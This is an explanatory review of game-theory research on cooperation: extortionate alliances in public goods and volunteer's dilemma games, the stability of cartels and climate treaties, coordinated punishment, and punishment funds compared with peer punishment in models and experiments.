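PsyPost's *Together we are strong* (2014), a press release from the Max Planck Society, reports calculations in which an alliance's control depends mainly on the number of allies, and less on whether they coordinate every move or only share a strategy.

In the public goods game, the limit on extortion depends on what the outsiders can earn while all the allies withhold. That amount is the same whether the allies decide to withhold together or separately, so the required share is (r − 1)/r in both cases.

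Moving together helps a small alliance fix the outsiders' average payoff at a chosen value. In the eight-player game, two allies who move together can hold it at 0.5. The outsiders can't average more than 0.5 when both allies withhold, or less than 0.5 when both contribute, so the pair can always push the average back toward 0.5. If the two move separately, one may already be withholding while the outsiders earn up to 0.75, and he can do nothing more to lower their payoff. By Hilbe and colleagues' formula, allies who share only a strategy need at least three members.

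### When one volunteer is enough

Alliances have much less power in the volunteer's dilemma. In this game, everybody receives a benefit b if at least one player pays a cost c, and further volunteers add nothing. For example, when a group of neighbours has a power cut, only one of them needs to call the electricity company.

Outsiders can always provide the benefit themselves by taking turns. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, four outsiders who do this earn an average of 1.25 each, while allies who never volunteer earn 1.5 each. In a group of eight, each member of an alliance of four can therefore earn at most 1.2 times as much as an outsider. In an alliance of seven, each member can earn at most three times as much as the one outsider, who earns 0.5 by volunteering every round. Hilbe and colleagues give this upper limit as b/(b − c) for a group of any size.

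Generosity also works differently here, because a generous player may earn more than the others. A generous strategy takes the payoff for full cooperation as its baseline, but the group can do better than that, since all the costs except one are wasted when everybody volunteers. An alliance can fix an outsider's payoff only if he is the only outsider, and then only at b − c, which he could get by volunteering.

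### Which strategy serves the allies best?

Hilbe and colleagues compared the three kinds of alliance in simulated public goods games with seven players, r = 3 and c = 1. The extortionate and generous allies used strategies with a slope of 0.85, and the fair allies used proportional tit-for-tat. The outsiders used randomly chosen memory-one strategies. The results are averages over 500 groups.

Extortionate alliances had the largest advantage over outsiders, and fair alliances produced the most equal payoffs. But once an alliance was large enough, its members earned the most in absolute terms by being generous. Hilbe and colleagues explain that fair and extortionate allies retaliate when outsiders exploit them, which also hurts the other allies. In this game each player gets back 3/7 of every contribution, so three or more allies together receive more than one of them contributes. Withholding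 a contribution to punish an outsider therefore leaves the alliance worse off, unless the outsider changes his behaviour.

These outsiders each kept the same strategy throughout, so the simulations show how the alliances do against a random mixture of opponents but cannot show whether any alliance would teach outsiders to cooperate.

### Would outsiders give in?

In theory, extortion gives outsiders a reason to cooperate. As long as the effective slope is positive, they earn more on average when the allies earn more, so as a group they do best by contributing in every round. PsyPost reports that, in the model, an extortionate alliance can promote some cooperation among outsiders for this reason.

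However, the best outcome for the outsiders as a group may not be the best for each of them. With four extortionate allies and an effective slope of 0.65, each of the four outsiders earns 0.65 if they all contribute. If one of them stops, the allies cut back too, and the outsiders' average falls to 0.49. But the one who stopped earns 1.24, while the other three earn 0.24 each. Because the alliance punishes the outsiders jointly, an outsider can still gain by free-riding on the others.

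A single outsider gains by contributing only if this leads the allies to contribute enough more. In the eight-player game, each contribution returns 0.25 to him, so the allies must make at least three more contributions for him to break even. A fair alliance of six makes exactly three more, if the other outsider doesn't change what he does. Only an alliance of seven gives the remaining player a clear reason to contribute. An alliance therefore has to be much larger to make contributing worthwhile for each outsider than to extort without limit.

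People may also resist extortion even when giving in would earn them more. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had participants play the two-player prisoner's dilemma against either an extortionate or a generous strategy. Participants would have earned most by cooperating fully with either, but they cooperated about twice as often with the generous one. Holding back against the extortioner reduced its earnings even more than their own. Extortioners earned more than each of their opponents but less than generous players did.

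In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people try to extort each other, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down. This suggests that an alliance that keeps nearly everything would not get much cooperation. At an effective slope of 0.1, each of four outsiders gains only 0.1 a round even if all of them always contribute, so they may think they lose little by refusing.

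### Groups that choose a representative

Extortion was more successful in an experiment on climate negotiations. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues recruited 630 students at five German universities. Each student had 40 euros, and over ten rounds the group had to collect half of its members' money for a "climate account". Members kept whatever they had not contributed if the group succeeded, but if it failed, there was a 90 percent chance that they all lost it. Each group played three such games.

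Fifteen groups had six students who each decided for themselves, and another 15 had eighteen students who did the same. The remaining 15 groups also had eighteen students, divided into six "countries" of three. One student in each country decided how much of the three members' combined 120 euros to contribute, while the other two watched. The computer picked these representatives at random for the first game. Before each of the other two games, each country could vote to keep or replace its representative, and in most groups the members could first read pledges from all three candidates. A country resembles an alliance of three whose members always act together, although the experimenters put it together.

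Representing others seems to have made people less cooperative. Even in the first game, before any election, representatives contributed less than students in the groups of six who played for themselves. The representatives re-elected after that game had contributed less than those voted out. After the second game, countries elected a higher proportion of candidates with selfish pledges, meaning pledges to give less than the others or less than their fair share of 60 euros. Voters mostly chose candidates like themselves. Students with selfish pledges gave 71 percent of their votes to selfish candidates, and those with fair pledges gave 79 percent of theirs to fair ones.

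In 34 of 42 cases, a selfish representative who won re-election was selfish again in the next game. But the other players increasingly made up for what the selfish ones failed to give. The table shows in how many of the 15 groups they made up the whole shortfall.

| Who decided | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six students | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Eighteen students | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Six representatives | 4 | 9 | 10 |

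Fair players gave more from game to game, while the selfish players' contributions did not rise significantly. Both groups earned more over time, and the gap between them widened. Milinski and colleagues conclude that the selfish players were extortioners because they earned more than the rest, behaved consistently and made it more worthwhile for the others to cover the shortfall than to let the group fail.

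Much of the pressure to give in comes from the game itself. If a student has contributed 20 euros and sees in the last round that the group is 4 euros short, he can pay the 4 euros and keep 16. If he refuses, he has a one in ten chance of keeping 20, which is worth only 2 euros on average. An ordinary public goods game has no point at which one person's contribution decides the outcome for the whole group. Milinski and colleagues also suspect that people tolerated extortion here because resisting it put their whole payoff at risk.

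It is less clear that the selfish players' strategies made the others cooperate. Milinski and colleagues did not test whether the selfish players adjusted their contributions in the way a ZD strategy requires, and someone who always gave the same small amount could also meet their three criteria. A group that reaches its target must have made up for any shortfall, so the table mainly shows that groups became better at reaching the target. Testing whether extortion helped would have required selfish representatives who did not extort, but Milinski and colleagues make only a hypothetical comparison with such players.

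Delegation had mixed results. Groups with representatives contributed significantly less over the three games than groups of six students deciding for themselves. Groups with representatives reached the target more often than groups of eighteen in the last two games, but with 15 groups of each kind the difference was not statistically significant. This difference could also have come from having six people decide instead of eighteen.

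### Where do the allies come from?

Hilbe and colleagues show mathematically how much control a given number of allies would have over payoffs, but they assume that the alliance already exists. Its members have agreed on a strategy and cannot reconsider it in the model, although an ally might earn more by leaving. In a population where strategies spread by imitation, there is no guarantee that half of a randomly formed group will share a strategy.

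Hilbe and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they planned to study how alliances form and whether evolution would favour some kinds over others. But in the evolutionary simulations they published the following year, players still acted separately, and there seems to be no later model in which ZD alliances themselves evolve.

Later work has used such alliances as a design tool instead. In *Egoistic Incentives Based on Zero-Determinant Alliances for Large-Scale Systems* (2020), some players move first and others respond, and ZD players act as regulators who influence what their neighbours earn. When several regulators face the same player, they must all respond to that player's move in the same way so that the rules are consistent. The designer requires this alliance, which avoids the question of why the regulators would choose to form one.

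## Why would self-interested members join an alliance and stay in it?

An alliance that contributes to a common project also benefits players outside the alliance. Suppose some players in the eight-player game form an alliance. They all contribute if this leaves each of them better off than if nobody contributed, and otherwise they all withhold. The outsiders never contribute. Each contribution takes 1 from the contributor and returns 0.25 to every player, so when k allies contribute, each ally earns 0.25k − 1 and each outsider earns 0.25k.

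| Allies | Each ally earns | Each outsider earns | An ally who leaves would earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 1.00 | – | 1.75 |

Four allies would only break even by contributing, so they contribute nothing. Five allies gain 0.25 each by contributing. If one of them leaves, the other four stop contributing and the one who left earns 0, so nobody leaves. Six allies earn 0.50 each, but a member who leaves earns 1.25 from the five who still contribute. Alliances of seven and eight lose members for the same reason. So only an alliance of five both contributes and keeps its members, and each of the three outsiders earns five times as much as each ally.

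Forming the alliance is thus a social dilemma too, because each player wants it to exist but would rather others joined. Five of the eight players can be chosen in 56 ways, and nothing in the game determines which five will join. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, note that such games have an equilibrium in which each player joins with some probability. If the eight players decide simultaneously, that probability is 32 percent, and five or more of them join only 8 percent of the time. Nobody joining is also an equilibrium, since a lone ally achieves nothing.

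An alliance gains by contributing only if it has more than n/r members. With r fixed at 2, a group of 100 needs 51 allies, who gain only 0.02 each. If r grows with the group so that each contribution still returns 0.25 to each person, five allies are enough in a group of any size, but in a group of 100 they would support 95 free riders.

Allies may also have to share the cost of running the alliance. If monitoring costs 2 in total, each member of a five-member alliance would lose 0.15 by contributing, while each member of a six-member alliance would gain 0.17. The self-enforcing alliance therefore has six members. A higher running cost can thus make the alliance larger, although in this example the whole group earns 4 instead of 5.

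### Two tests from the theory of cartels

Economists studying cartels faced the same problem. Firms in a cartel hold back output to raise the price, while firms outside it sell as much as they like at the higher price and earn more. George Stigler argued that this makes cartels hard to form and maintain. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (1983), d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues replied that a firm should also consider how its departure would affect the price. They called a cartel internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining.

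The alliance of five passes both tests, because its members would lose by leaving and an outsider who joined would cut his payoff from 1.25 to 0.50. An alliance of four fails the external test, because a fifth member would raise his payoff from 0 to 0.25 by joining.

d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has a stable cartel. To find one, start with a single firm and add others as long as the next one gains by joining. When this process stops, no outsider wants to join, and no member wants to leave because that would reverse a step that paid. In the eight-player game, however, the process would not get going, because the first four players gain nothing by joining. Stable cartels can also be small. In one of d'Aspremont and colleagues' examples, the stable cartel has three members however many firms the industry contains.

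In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied treaties that no third party can enforce and concluded that they can do little when many countries share a resource. Barrett's *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, applies the two tests to ten identical countries that each decide how much pollution to cut. Without a treaty, each country earns 3,800. The stable treaty has three signatories, which earn 4,600 each, while the other seven countries earn 6,200 each. If all ten cooperated, each would earn 20,000, so the stable treaty achieves only about 12 percent of the possible gain.

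The treaty is so small because a departure has only a mild effect. If one of four signatories leaves, the other three only reduce their cuts from 160 units to 120. The country that leaves loses 2,400 because total cuts are smaller, but it saves 3,000 on its own cuts, so it gains by leaving. In the eight-player game, by contrast, one departure from the alliance of five ends all contributions.

Real treaties often have far more members than this theory predicts. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) notes that 37 countries committed to reducing emissions under the Kyoto Protocol and that nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement. Some of the difference may arise because treaties that require little can attract more participants, as Harstad also finds. But he describes how a demanding treaty can gain members too. If a country stays out, the others may sign only a short-term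 agreement and wait for that country to return. Countries invest less in green technology when new talks are near, because those that have already invested are likely to get stricter limits. Staying out therefore does more damage, which gives countries more reason to join.

Members may also stay if they expect one departure to lead to others. This expectation doesn't hold the full alliance together in the eight-player game with r = 2. If one player leaves and others follow until five remain, he still earns 1.25, compared with 1 in the full alliance. The expectation can hold an alliance together with r = 3. The smallest alliance that benefits its members then has three players, and outsiders earn 1.125 when it forms. Six allies would earn 1.25 each, so they would stay together if each expected his departure to reduce the alliance to three.

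### Why people refuse a partial alliance

Kosfeld and colleagues tested the theory at the University of Amsterdam with 88 participants, who played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, everyone received 20 points and said whether they were willing to join an organisation. The volunteers learned how many people had volunteered, then voted on whether to form the organisation, which required unanimity. If it was formed, its members had to contribute all 20 points and share a cost of 2 points, while outsiders could contribute as much or as little as they liked.

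In half of the groups, each point contributed returned 0.4 points to each group member, so an organisation needed three members to be worthwhile. In the other half, it returned 0.65 points, so two members were enough. Self-interested volunteers should have accepted any organisation that met the minimum size, but they often refused.

| Volunteers | Set up the organisation (return of 0.4) | Set up the organisation (return of 0.65) |
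|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 38% |
| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 4 | 69% | 91% |

Groups set up an organisation in 95 of 220 rounds at the lower return and 132 of 220 at the higher one. All four players belonged to 83 percent of these organisations at the lower return and 68 percent at the higher one. These four-player organisations were not failed attempts to form smaller ones, because volunteers on average put the chance that all four would volunteer above 60 percent.

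Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals mainly to a dislike of unequal payoffs. At the lower return, three members would earn 23.3 points each, while an outsider who contributed nothing would earn 44. If nobody contributed, everyone would earn 20. The organisation gives a member 3.3 points more but puts him 20.7 points behind the outsider. He would refuse it if each point of that gap bothered him as much as losing 0.16 points. At the higher return, the gap is the same but the member gains 18.3 points, so he would refuse only if each point of the gap bothered him as much as losing 0.89 points. This fits the finding that three volunteers accepted the organisation more often at the higher return.

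Some volunteers may have refused simply because they could earn more without an organisation. At the higher return, participants without one still contributed 8.5 points on average and so earned about 34 each, while members of a two-person organisation would have earned only 25 each if the outsiders gave nothing. But members of a three-person organisation would have earned 38 each, and volunteers refused 63 percent of those too. Since the same four people met repeatedly, some volunteers may have refused to persuade the fourth to join later. Organisations of all four did become more common over time, while smaller ones did not.

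Whatever the motive, these refusals can make a full alliance stable. If the allies in the eight-player game refused to contribute unless all eight joined, a player who left would earn 0 instead of 1. Self-interested players would struggle to make this threat believable, because five of them could still gain 0.25 each by contributing anyway. People who resent free riders may be more willing to carry out the threat.

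However, refusing to join is risky because the group may end up with no organisation at all. At the lower return, participants who could form an organisation contributed 10.6 points on average, compared with 5.0 in control groups that could not. At the higher return, the averages were 14.1 and 12.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. The organisation enforced its rules perfectly, so the experiment tested whether people would join but not whether they would obey.

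### Punishers who wait for one another

Players can also form an alliance to punish defectors. A lone punisher pays a great deal to discipline a whole group, so punishers usually die out when they are rare. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, modelled punishers who first find out whether there are enough of them. Groups of 18 form and stay together for 25 rounds on average. Cooperating costs a player 1 and, in one version, produces a benefit of 4 that the whole group shares. The first round has three steps:

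1. Each punisher pays 1.5 to signal that he is willing to punish.
2. If enough others have signalled, the punishers cooperate. If not, they defect. The nonpunishers always defect in this round.
3. If enough punishers signalled, they fine each defector 1.5. Otherwise they punish nobody.

In later rounds, everyone tries to cooperate if the group punished the last defection, but each player still defects 10 percent of the time. Punishers keep fining defectors as long as enough others do.

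A fine costs each of m punishers 1.5/m², so its total cost falls as more take part. Boyd and colleagues justify this by arguing that a greatly outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt any of his punishers. A lone punisher would pay 25.5 in the first round to fine the 17 others, while four punishers would each pay only 1.3 to fine the other 14. Later, the lone punisher would pay about 2.55 a round to fine occasional defections, almost as much as the 2.7 he gains from cooperation, while each of the four would pay about 0.16.

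Suppose a punisher acts only if at least three others signal. If a group has exactly four punishers, each is indispensable, like the members of the five-player alliance. If it has fewer, their signals have no effect. If it has more, any one of them would gain by not punishing, because the others would still maintain cooperation. Punishers therefore spread only when groups with exactly four are common enough. As punishers become more common, more groups have more than four, so the population settles at a mixture of punishers and nonpunishers.

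This makes it hard for punishers to get started. If they make up 1 percent of the population and groups form at random, a punisher has about a one in 1,600 chance of being grouped with at least three others. The odds improve if group members are slightly related, because relatives are more likely to share a strategy. Boyd and colleagues use a relatedness of 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups. This raises the chance that any other member of a punisher's group is also a punisher from 1 percent to about 8 percent. If these chances were independent, about one punisher in seven would find enough partners.

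With this relatedness and a benefit of 4, rare punishers could spread if they needed one, two or three partners. They could not spread with a benefit of 2. If the total cost of a fine did not fall as more punishers took part, punishers would have to be much more common before selection favoured them.

A player might also fake the signal, hoping that others will do the punishing. Boyd and colleagues add such liars to their model, who signal and cooperate in the first round but never punish. They argue that signalling requires too large a sacrifice for lying to be worthwhile. A liar loses 1.5 by signalling and a net 0.78 by cooperating, but avoids a punishment of only 1.5. From the second round on, he earns the same as a nonpunisher. Because the signal deters liars only if it requires a large sacrifice, a promise that requires none would not be enough. Boyd and colleagues consider their model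 a worst case because everyone starts as a stranger, whereas members of lasting groups might judge each other by past behaviour.

Second-order free riders, who cooperate when they see enough signals but never punish, do not destroy the alliance either. They avoid the first round's fines and replace the nonpunishers, but they don't replace the punishers, because some groups still have exactly the number of punishers they need. However, the model does not let defectors fight back, and *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) finds that coordinated punishment does not spread when they can.

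### Alliances that grow out of shared fights

Alliances may also form among individuals who don't calculate whether to join. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008) simulates groups, typically of 10 to 30 members, who fight over status or mates. When two members fight, each of the others has a 50 percent chance of noticing and may then help one side. The chance of helping is 5 percent for a fighter they have no feelings about, and rises with their affinity for the fighter.

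A side's strength is its members' average fighting ability times the square of their number. Three fighters with an ability of 3 each have a combined strength of 27, so they beat a lone fighter with an ability of 10 about 73 percent of the time. Winning together raises the winners' affinity for each other by 1, and in the main simulations losing together raises it by 0.5. Affinity between opponents falls by 0.5. All these feelings fade over time.

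Strong alliances can appear suddenly after a small increase in group size, in how many fights members notice, in how ready they are to help, or in how long they remember past support. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* reports a similarly abrupt change in a different model. Once strong alliances form, members of the same alliance do about equally well whatever their fighting ability, but some alliances can do much better than others, so the group as a whole may remain unequal.

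Whether one alliance takes over depends on how far newcomers inherit social ties when they replace members who die. If they inherit few or none, a few rival alliances persist, because deaths shrink the existing alliances and newcomers have to form their own ties. If newcomers inherit the ties of a parent or role model, larger alliances win more fights, attract more successors and grow further. A single alliance can then absorb the whole group within several generations.

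This model does not include the dilemma in the eight-player game. Helping harms the helper only if its side loses, and winners share the prize, so a member has no reason to let others fight in its place. The model fits a struggle against a dominant individual better than a project that benefits everyone. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that a group-wide alliance could encourage norms that favour the group's interests, but they do not model how.

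In some simulations, the dominant alliance was fairly stable as long as at least one individual stayed outside it. Fights against outsiders strengthened the members' ties. Once everyone had joined, members could fight only each other, and the alliance soon fell apart.

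## When does a punishment fund set up in advance outlast punishment by individuals?

The punishers in Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model find out beforehand who is willing to help, but they still pay for each fine as the need arises. People can also pay for punishment before they know whether anyone will defect. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, call this pool punishment and compare it to paying for a police force. In peer punishment, individuals pay after the game to fine defectors themselves. Many small societies hire an enforcer, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that finance their own enforcement of rules for mountain meadows, irrigation systems and inshore fisheries.

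A punishment fund has the advantage of exposing second-order free riders, the contributors who leave punishment to others. Its drawback is that it costs money even when everybody contributes, whereas individual punishers then pay nothing.

### Who is willing to punish?

Fining second-order free riders to deter them makes room for third-order free riders, who save money by fining only defectors. Fining third-order free riders makes room for a fourth order, and so on without end.

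As long as everybody contributes, second-order free riders behave exactly like peer punishers, so even determined punishers can't tell whom to fine. The threat of a fine therefore doesn't stop second-order free riders from spreading by drift.

Players pay into a fund before the game, so it is clear who supports punishment even if nobody defects. The fund can then fine anyone who has not paid. Because a single payment finances the fines for both defectors and non-payers, nobody can support one kind of punishment without the other, which ends the regress of punishing those who fail to punish.

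### A game that players can leave

Sigmund and colleagues put this reasoning into a model. Random groups of five, drawn from a population of 100, get the chance to play a public goods game, and each player uses one of five strategies:

- Contributors pay 1 towards the common good but nothing for punishment, so they are the second-order free riders.
- Defectors join the game and pay nothing.
- Abstainers stay out and earn a fixed income of 1 elsewhere.
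- Fund-payers pay 1 towards the common good and, beforehand, a fee of 0.7 into the fund. Each fund-payer in the group adds 0.7 to the fine for every offender.
- Peer punishers pay 1 towards the common good, then spend 0.7 on each defector in their group to take 0.7 from him.

Each contribution is tripled and shared among the other participants only. A contributor therefore gets back nothing from his own contribution, whereas in the eight-player game he gets back 0.25 of it. *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2015) compares this rule to the "sick clubs" of working men in nineteenth-century England, whose members contributed to help anyone who fell ill. The rule also keeps the dilemma intact when few people take part. If two participants shared everything equally, each would get back 1.5 from his own contribution of 1 and would have no reason to withhold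 it.

Suppose that four members of a group all use the same kind of punishment. The table shows what the fifth player earns.

| The fifth player… | Four fund-payers, fining only defectors | Four fund-payers, fining all non-payers | Four peer punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| does the same as the others | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2 |
| contributes but pays for no punishment | 2 | −0.8 | 2 |
| defects | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
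| stays out | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fifth player receives 3 from the other four players' contributions. If he contributes and pays into the fund, he spends 1.7 and keeps 1.3. If he defects, he spends nothing but is fined 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, which leaves him with 0.2. If he contributes but doesn't pay into the fund, he keeps 2 if the fund doesn't fine him and ends up at −0.8 if it does. A fined contributor does worse than a defector because he has also paid for his contribution.

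A fund that fines only defectors loses its payers, because each can save 0.7 by leaving punishment to others. Once the fund fines all non-payers, including peer punishers, every alternative to paying is worse. Among peer punishers, contributors do exactly as well as everyone else.

### How punishers get started

A punishment fund is hard to start among defectors. If one player in a group of five pays into the fund and the other four defect, the payer earns −1.7, while each defector receives 0.75 from the payer's contribution and keeps 0.05 after the fine. Players who pay into the fund earn more than the defectors in their group only if at least four of the five pay.

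The option to stay out gets around this. In a population of contributors, a lone defector earns 3 while the contributors in other groups earn 2, so defectors spread. Once everybody defects, all earn 0, and abstainers, who earn 1, replace them. A single contributor among abstainers has nobody to play with and also earns 1, so he can gain an imitator by chance. The two contributors then earn 2 each when they play together, and contributors take over again. Fund-payers and peer punishers can enter a population of abstainers in the same way, since two fund-payers playing together earn 1.3 each and two peer punishers earn 2 each.

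Defectors may also be present when contributors return. But when most people abstain, groups are small, and some happen to consist only of contributors. Contributors can then earn more on average across all groups, even though defectors do better than contributors within every mixed group. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

Sigmund and colleagues calculated the long-run outcome when players always copy somebody who earns more and very rarely try a random strategy. The population then almost always consists of a single type. The table shows the share of time each type prevails in a population of 100.

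| Available punishment | Contributors | Defectors | Abstainers | Fund-payers | Peer punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 50% | – | – |
| Fund, fining only defectors | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% | – |
| Fund, fining all non-payers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Peer punishment | 2% | 2% | 2% | – | 94% |
| Both, fining only defectors | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0.3% | 95% |
| Both, fining second-order free riders too | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

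Peer punishment by itself gives the same result whether or not punishers also fine second-order free riders. Punishers can recognise a second-order free rider only when he fails to punish a defector, and in this calculation punishers, second-order free riders and defectors are never all present together.

Peer punishers have a 95 percent share because neutral drift is slow. A single contributor among them takes over with probability 1/100, and only one random switch in four produces a contributor, so peer punishment lasts for about 400 random switches. Every other state in that row lasts two to four switches. In a population of ten, the peer punishers' share would be only 68 percent because drift is faster.

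Even a fund that fines all non-payers does not displace peer punishers directly, because a lone fund-payer among them earns 1.3 while they earn nearly 2. The fund can take over only after drift has ended peer punishment and the population has moved to defection and then to abstention. Contributors, fund-payers and peer punishers are then equally likely to take over, and if contributors do, the cycle repeats. After each collapse of peer punishment, the fund therefore has about an even chance of being the next form of punishment to take over. Once it does, nothing can displace it, so it eventually prevails.

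The fund also needs a lower outside income than peer punishment does. Fund-payers can replace abstainers only if abstainers earn less than 1.3, while for peer punishers the limit is 2. With an outside income of 1.5, for example, peer punishment could evolve but a fund could not.

### Is the stability worth its price?

Sigmund and colleagues describe the result as a trade of efficiency for stability. With these numbers, the loss of efficiency is large. When everybody contributes, a peer punisher gains 1 more than by staying out, and a fund-payer gains 0.3 more. Even counting the periods of defection and abstention, the population averages about 1.95 over the long run with peer punishment and 1.3 with the fund, so it would do better with peer punishment despite the occasional collapse of cooperation.

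When players in simulations experimented more, choosing a strategy at random about 1 percent of the time, peer punishment could no longer sustain cooperation, and most players stayed out and earned 1. The fund survived much higher rates of experimentation. Its fee is therefore worth paying only in populations that random change disturbs often.

### What people choose

In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested whether people would choose to live under punishment. Their experiment, which had 84 participants, also forms the first chapter of Gürerk (2007), *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*. In each of 30 rounds, participants joined either a group without sanctions or one where members could pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member or to give them 1. Everyone then decided how much of 20 units to contribute.

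In the first round, 37 percent of participants chose the group with sanctions, and they earned less than the others because they punished heavily. From the fifth round on, high contributors in that group earned more than free riders in the group without sanctions. By the last round, 93 percent had chosen sanctions and contributed 19.4 units on average, while those who remained in the group without sanctions contributed nothing.

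These sanctions were a form of peer punishment, and second-order free riders went unpunished. Yet 63 percent of participants began punishing as soon as they moved to the group with sanctions, and about 42 percent of its high contributors still punished over the last 20 rounds. Gürerk attributes this to a tendency to conform. Punishers also gave up little by conforming, as they ended up earning less than 2 percent below other high contributors. Thirty rounds may have been too few for second-order free riding to undermine the group. The rewards were probably not responsible for the group's success, because in a later experiment in the thesis, a group with punishment alone did equally well, while contributions declined in a group with rewards alone.

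People may still prefer other forms of punishment when they have the choice. In the experiments in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, participants could move between groups with different rules. They all rejected ordinary peer punishment and chose either peer punishment with a chance to agree on a norm first or punishment by an elected judge. Without the chance to agree on a norm, the elected judge was the dominant choice.

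Zhang and colleagues divided 238 first-year students in Vienna into 18 groups of 12 to 14, who played 50 rounds. In each round, students chose between a game without punishment, one with peer punishment, one with a punishment fund, and staying out and receiving 0.5 units. Contributing cost 1 unit and gave the other players in the same game 3 units to share. The fund charged a fee of 0.5 units, and each person who paid it raised the fine by 1 unit. In half of the groups the fund fined only defectors, and in the other half it fined everyone who had not paid the fee. After every round, students saw how many people in their group had used each strategy and what it had earned.

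| | Fund fines only defectors | Fund fines all non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that settled on the fund | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Students choosing the fund, first round | 31% | 36% |
| Students choosing the fund, last round | 19% | 63% |
| Decisions to contribute, all rounds | 49% | 88% |

As Sigmund and colleagues had predicted, the fund succeeded only where it fined second-order free riders. Without those fines, students who chose the game with the fund paid into it in only 54 of 1,149 decisions.

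Peer punishment was predicted to dominate where the fund fined only defectors, but only three of those nine groups settled on it, and contributions fell over time. Where the fund fined all non-payers, peer punishment lasted better than expected. Students who chose it there punished in only 9 percent of their decisions and earned less when they did, but this was enough to keep free riding down to 16 percent.

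Students also earned almost as much with a fund that fined all non-payers as with peer punishment, averaging 1.46 units a round compared with 1.49. Full cooperation would have earned them 1.5 units with the fund and 2 with peer punishment, so students using the fund came close to their maximum, while those using peer punishment lost about a quarter of theirs to free riding and fines.

However, students who chose different games did not play together, so fund-payers could not fine peer punishers as they do in the model. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons*, made both kinds of punishment available within the same group. In each round, participants in fixed groups of five could take €0.40 and stay out, or join a public goods game and decide whether to contribute €0.50, which the experimenters multiplied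 by 3.1 and shared among everyone in the game. Six groups could use only peer punishment, six only a fund, and eight both. After ten rounds of the main game, punishment also applied to people who contributed but did not pay to punish, and the game continued for another 15 rounds.

In the groups with both options, a majority paid into the fund in 87.5 percent of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment fell almost to zero. Members had a strong incentive to pay, since someone who contributed but skipped the fund saved €0.50 and lost €4 if the other four members paid. Experience could have caused some of the change, because second-order fines always came later in the game, but it is unlikely to be the only cause, because groups with only peer punishment showed no significant change at the same point.

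In the groups that had only a fund, average earnings fell by about a third, to €0.51 a round, after second-order fines began. Traulsen and colleagues note that the participants would have earned more by switching from the fund to peer punishment. Some of their other results did not fit the theory. It predicted that in groups with both kinds of punishment, peer punishment would be more common before second-order fines began, but participants used the fund slightly more.

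### What if nobody can leave?

In both the model and these experiments with a fund, people could choose not to participate. When Sigmund and colleagues made participation compulsory, defectors took over. Frequent experimentation could lead the population to adopt the fund, but only temporarily. They accept that this limits the range of applications, since nobody can opt out of the global climate, for example. They refer to a 2009 paper by Mathew and Boyd on when optional participation allows cooperation to evolve.

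Even when participation is compulsory, a fund that everyone already pays into still deters free riding, because a lone free rider of either kind loses out. The difficulty is reaching that point from a population of defectors. Boyd and Mathew (2007), in *A Narrow Road to Cooperation*, discuss an earlier model in which the option to stay out helped peer punishers spread. Without that option, they explain, chance may eventually let punishers invade, but this can take so long that there is no punishment or cooperation most of the time.

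Even where people can leave, the success of peer punishment can depend on how those who stay out affect the common good. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption that they have no effect. For example, a patient who pays for private treatment may relieve a crowded public hospital, while an expert who leaves a knowledge-sharing group takes expertise away from it. In the paper's model, with groups of five, r = 3 and an outside income of 1, punishers prevailed 86 percent of the time if abstainers had no effect, 88 percent if each added 1 to the common good, and only 13 percent if each took 1 away. If staying out cost money instead of providing an income, defection nearly always took over.

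García and Traulsen also point to the assumption about who may punish whom. Peer punishment can survive even if defectors may punish contributors, but cooperation collapses if participants and abstainers may also punish each other. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection on the evolution of altruistic punishment* reports that, in simulations that added competition between groups, voluntary participation produced more cooperation than compulsory participation only in groups of 80 or more, and only when the outside income was between 0.8 and 1.0.

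An institution can sustain cooperation without an exit option if its fines are larger. In *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2012) assume that an authority already exists and sets a total fine of I times the number of participants, which the defectors split equally. In a group of five, a lone defector pays 5I, but if all five defect, each pays I.

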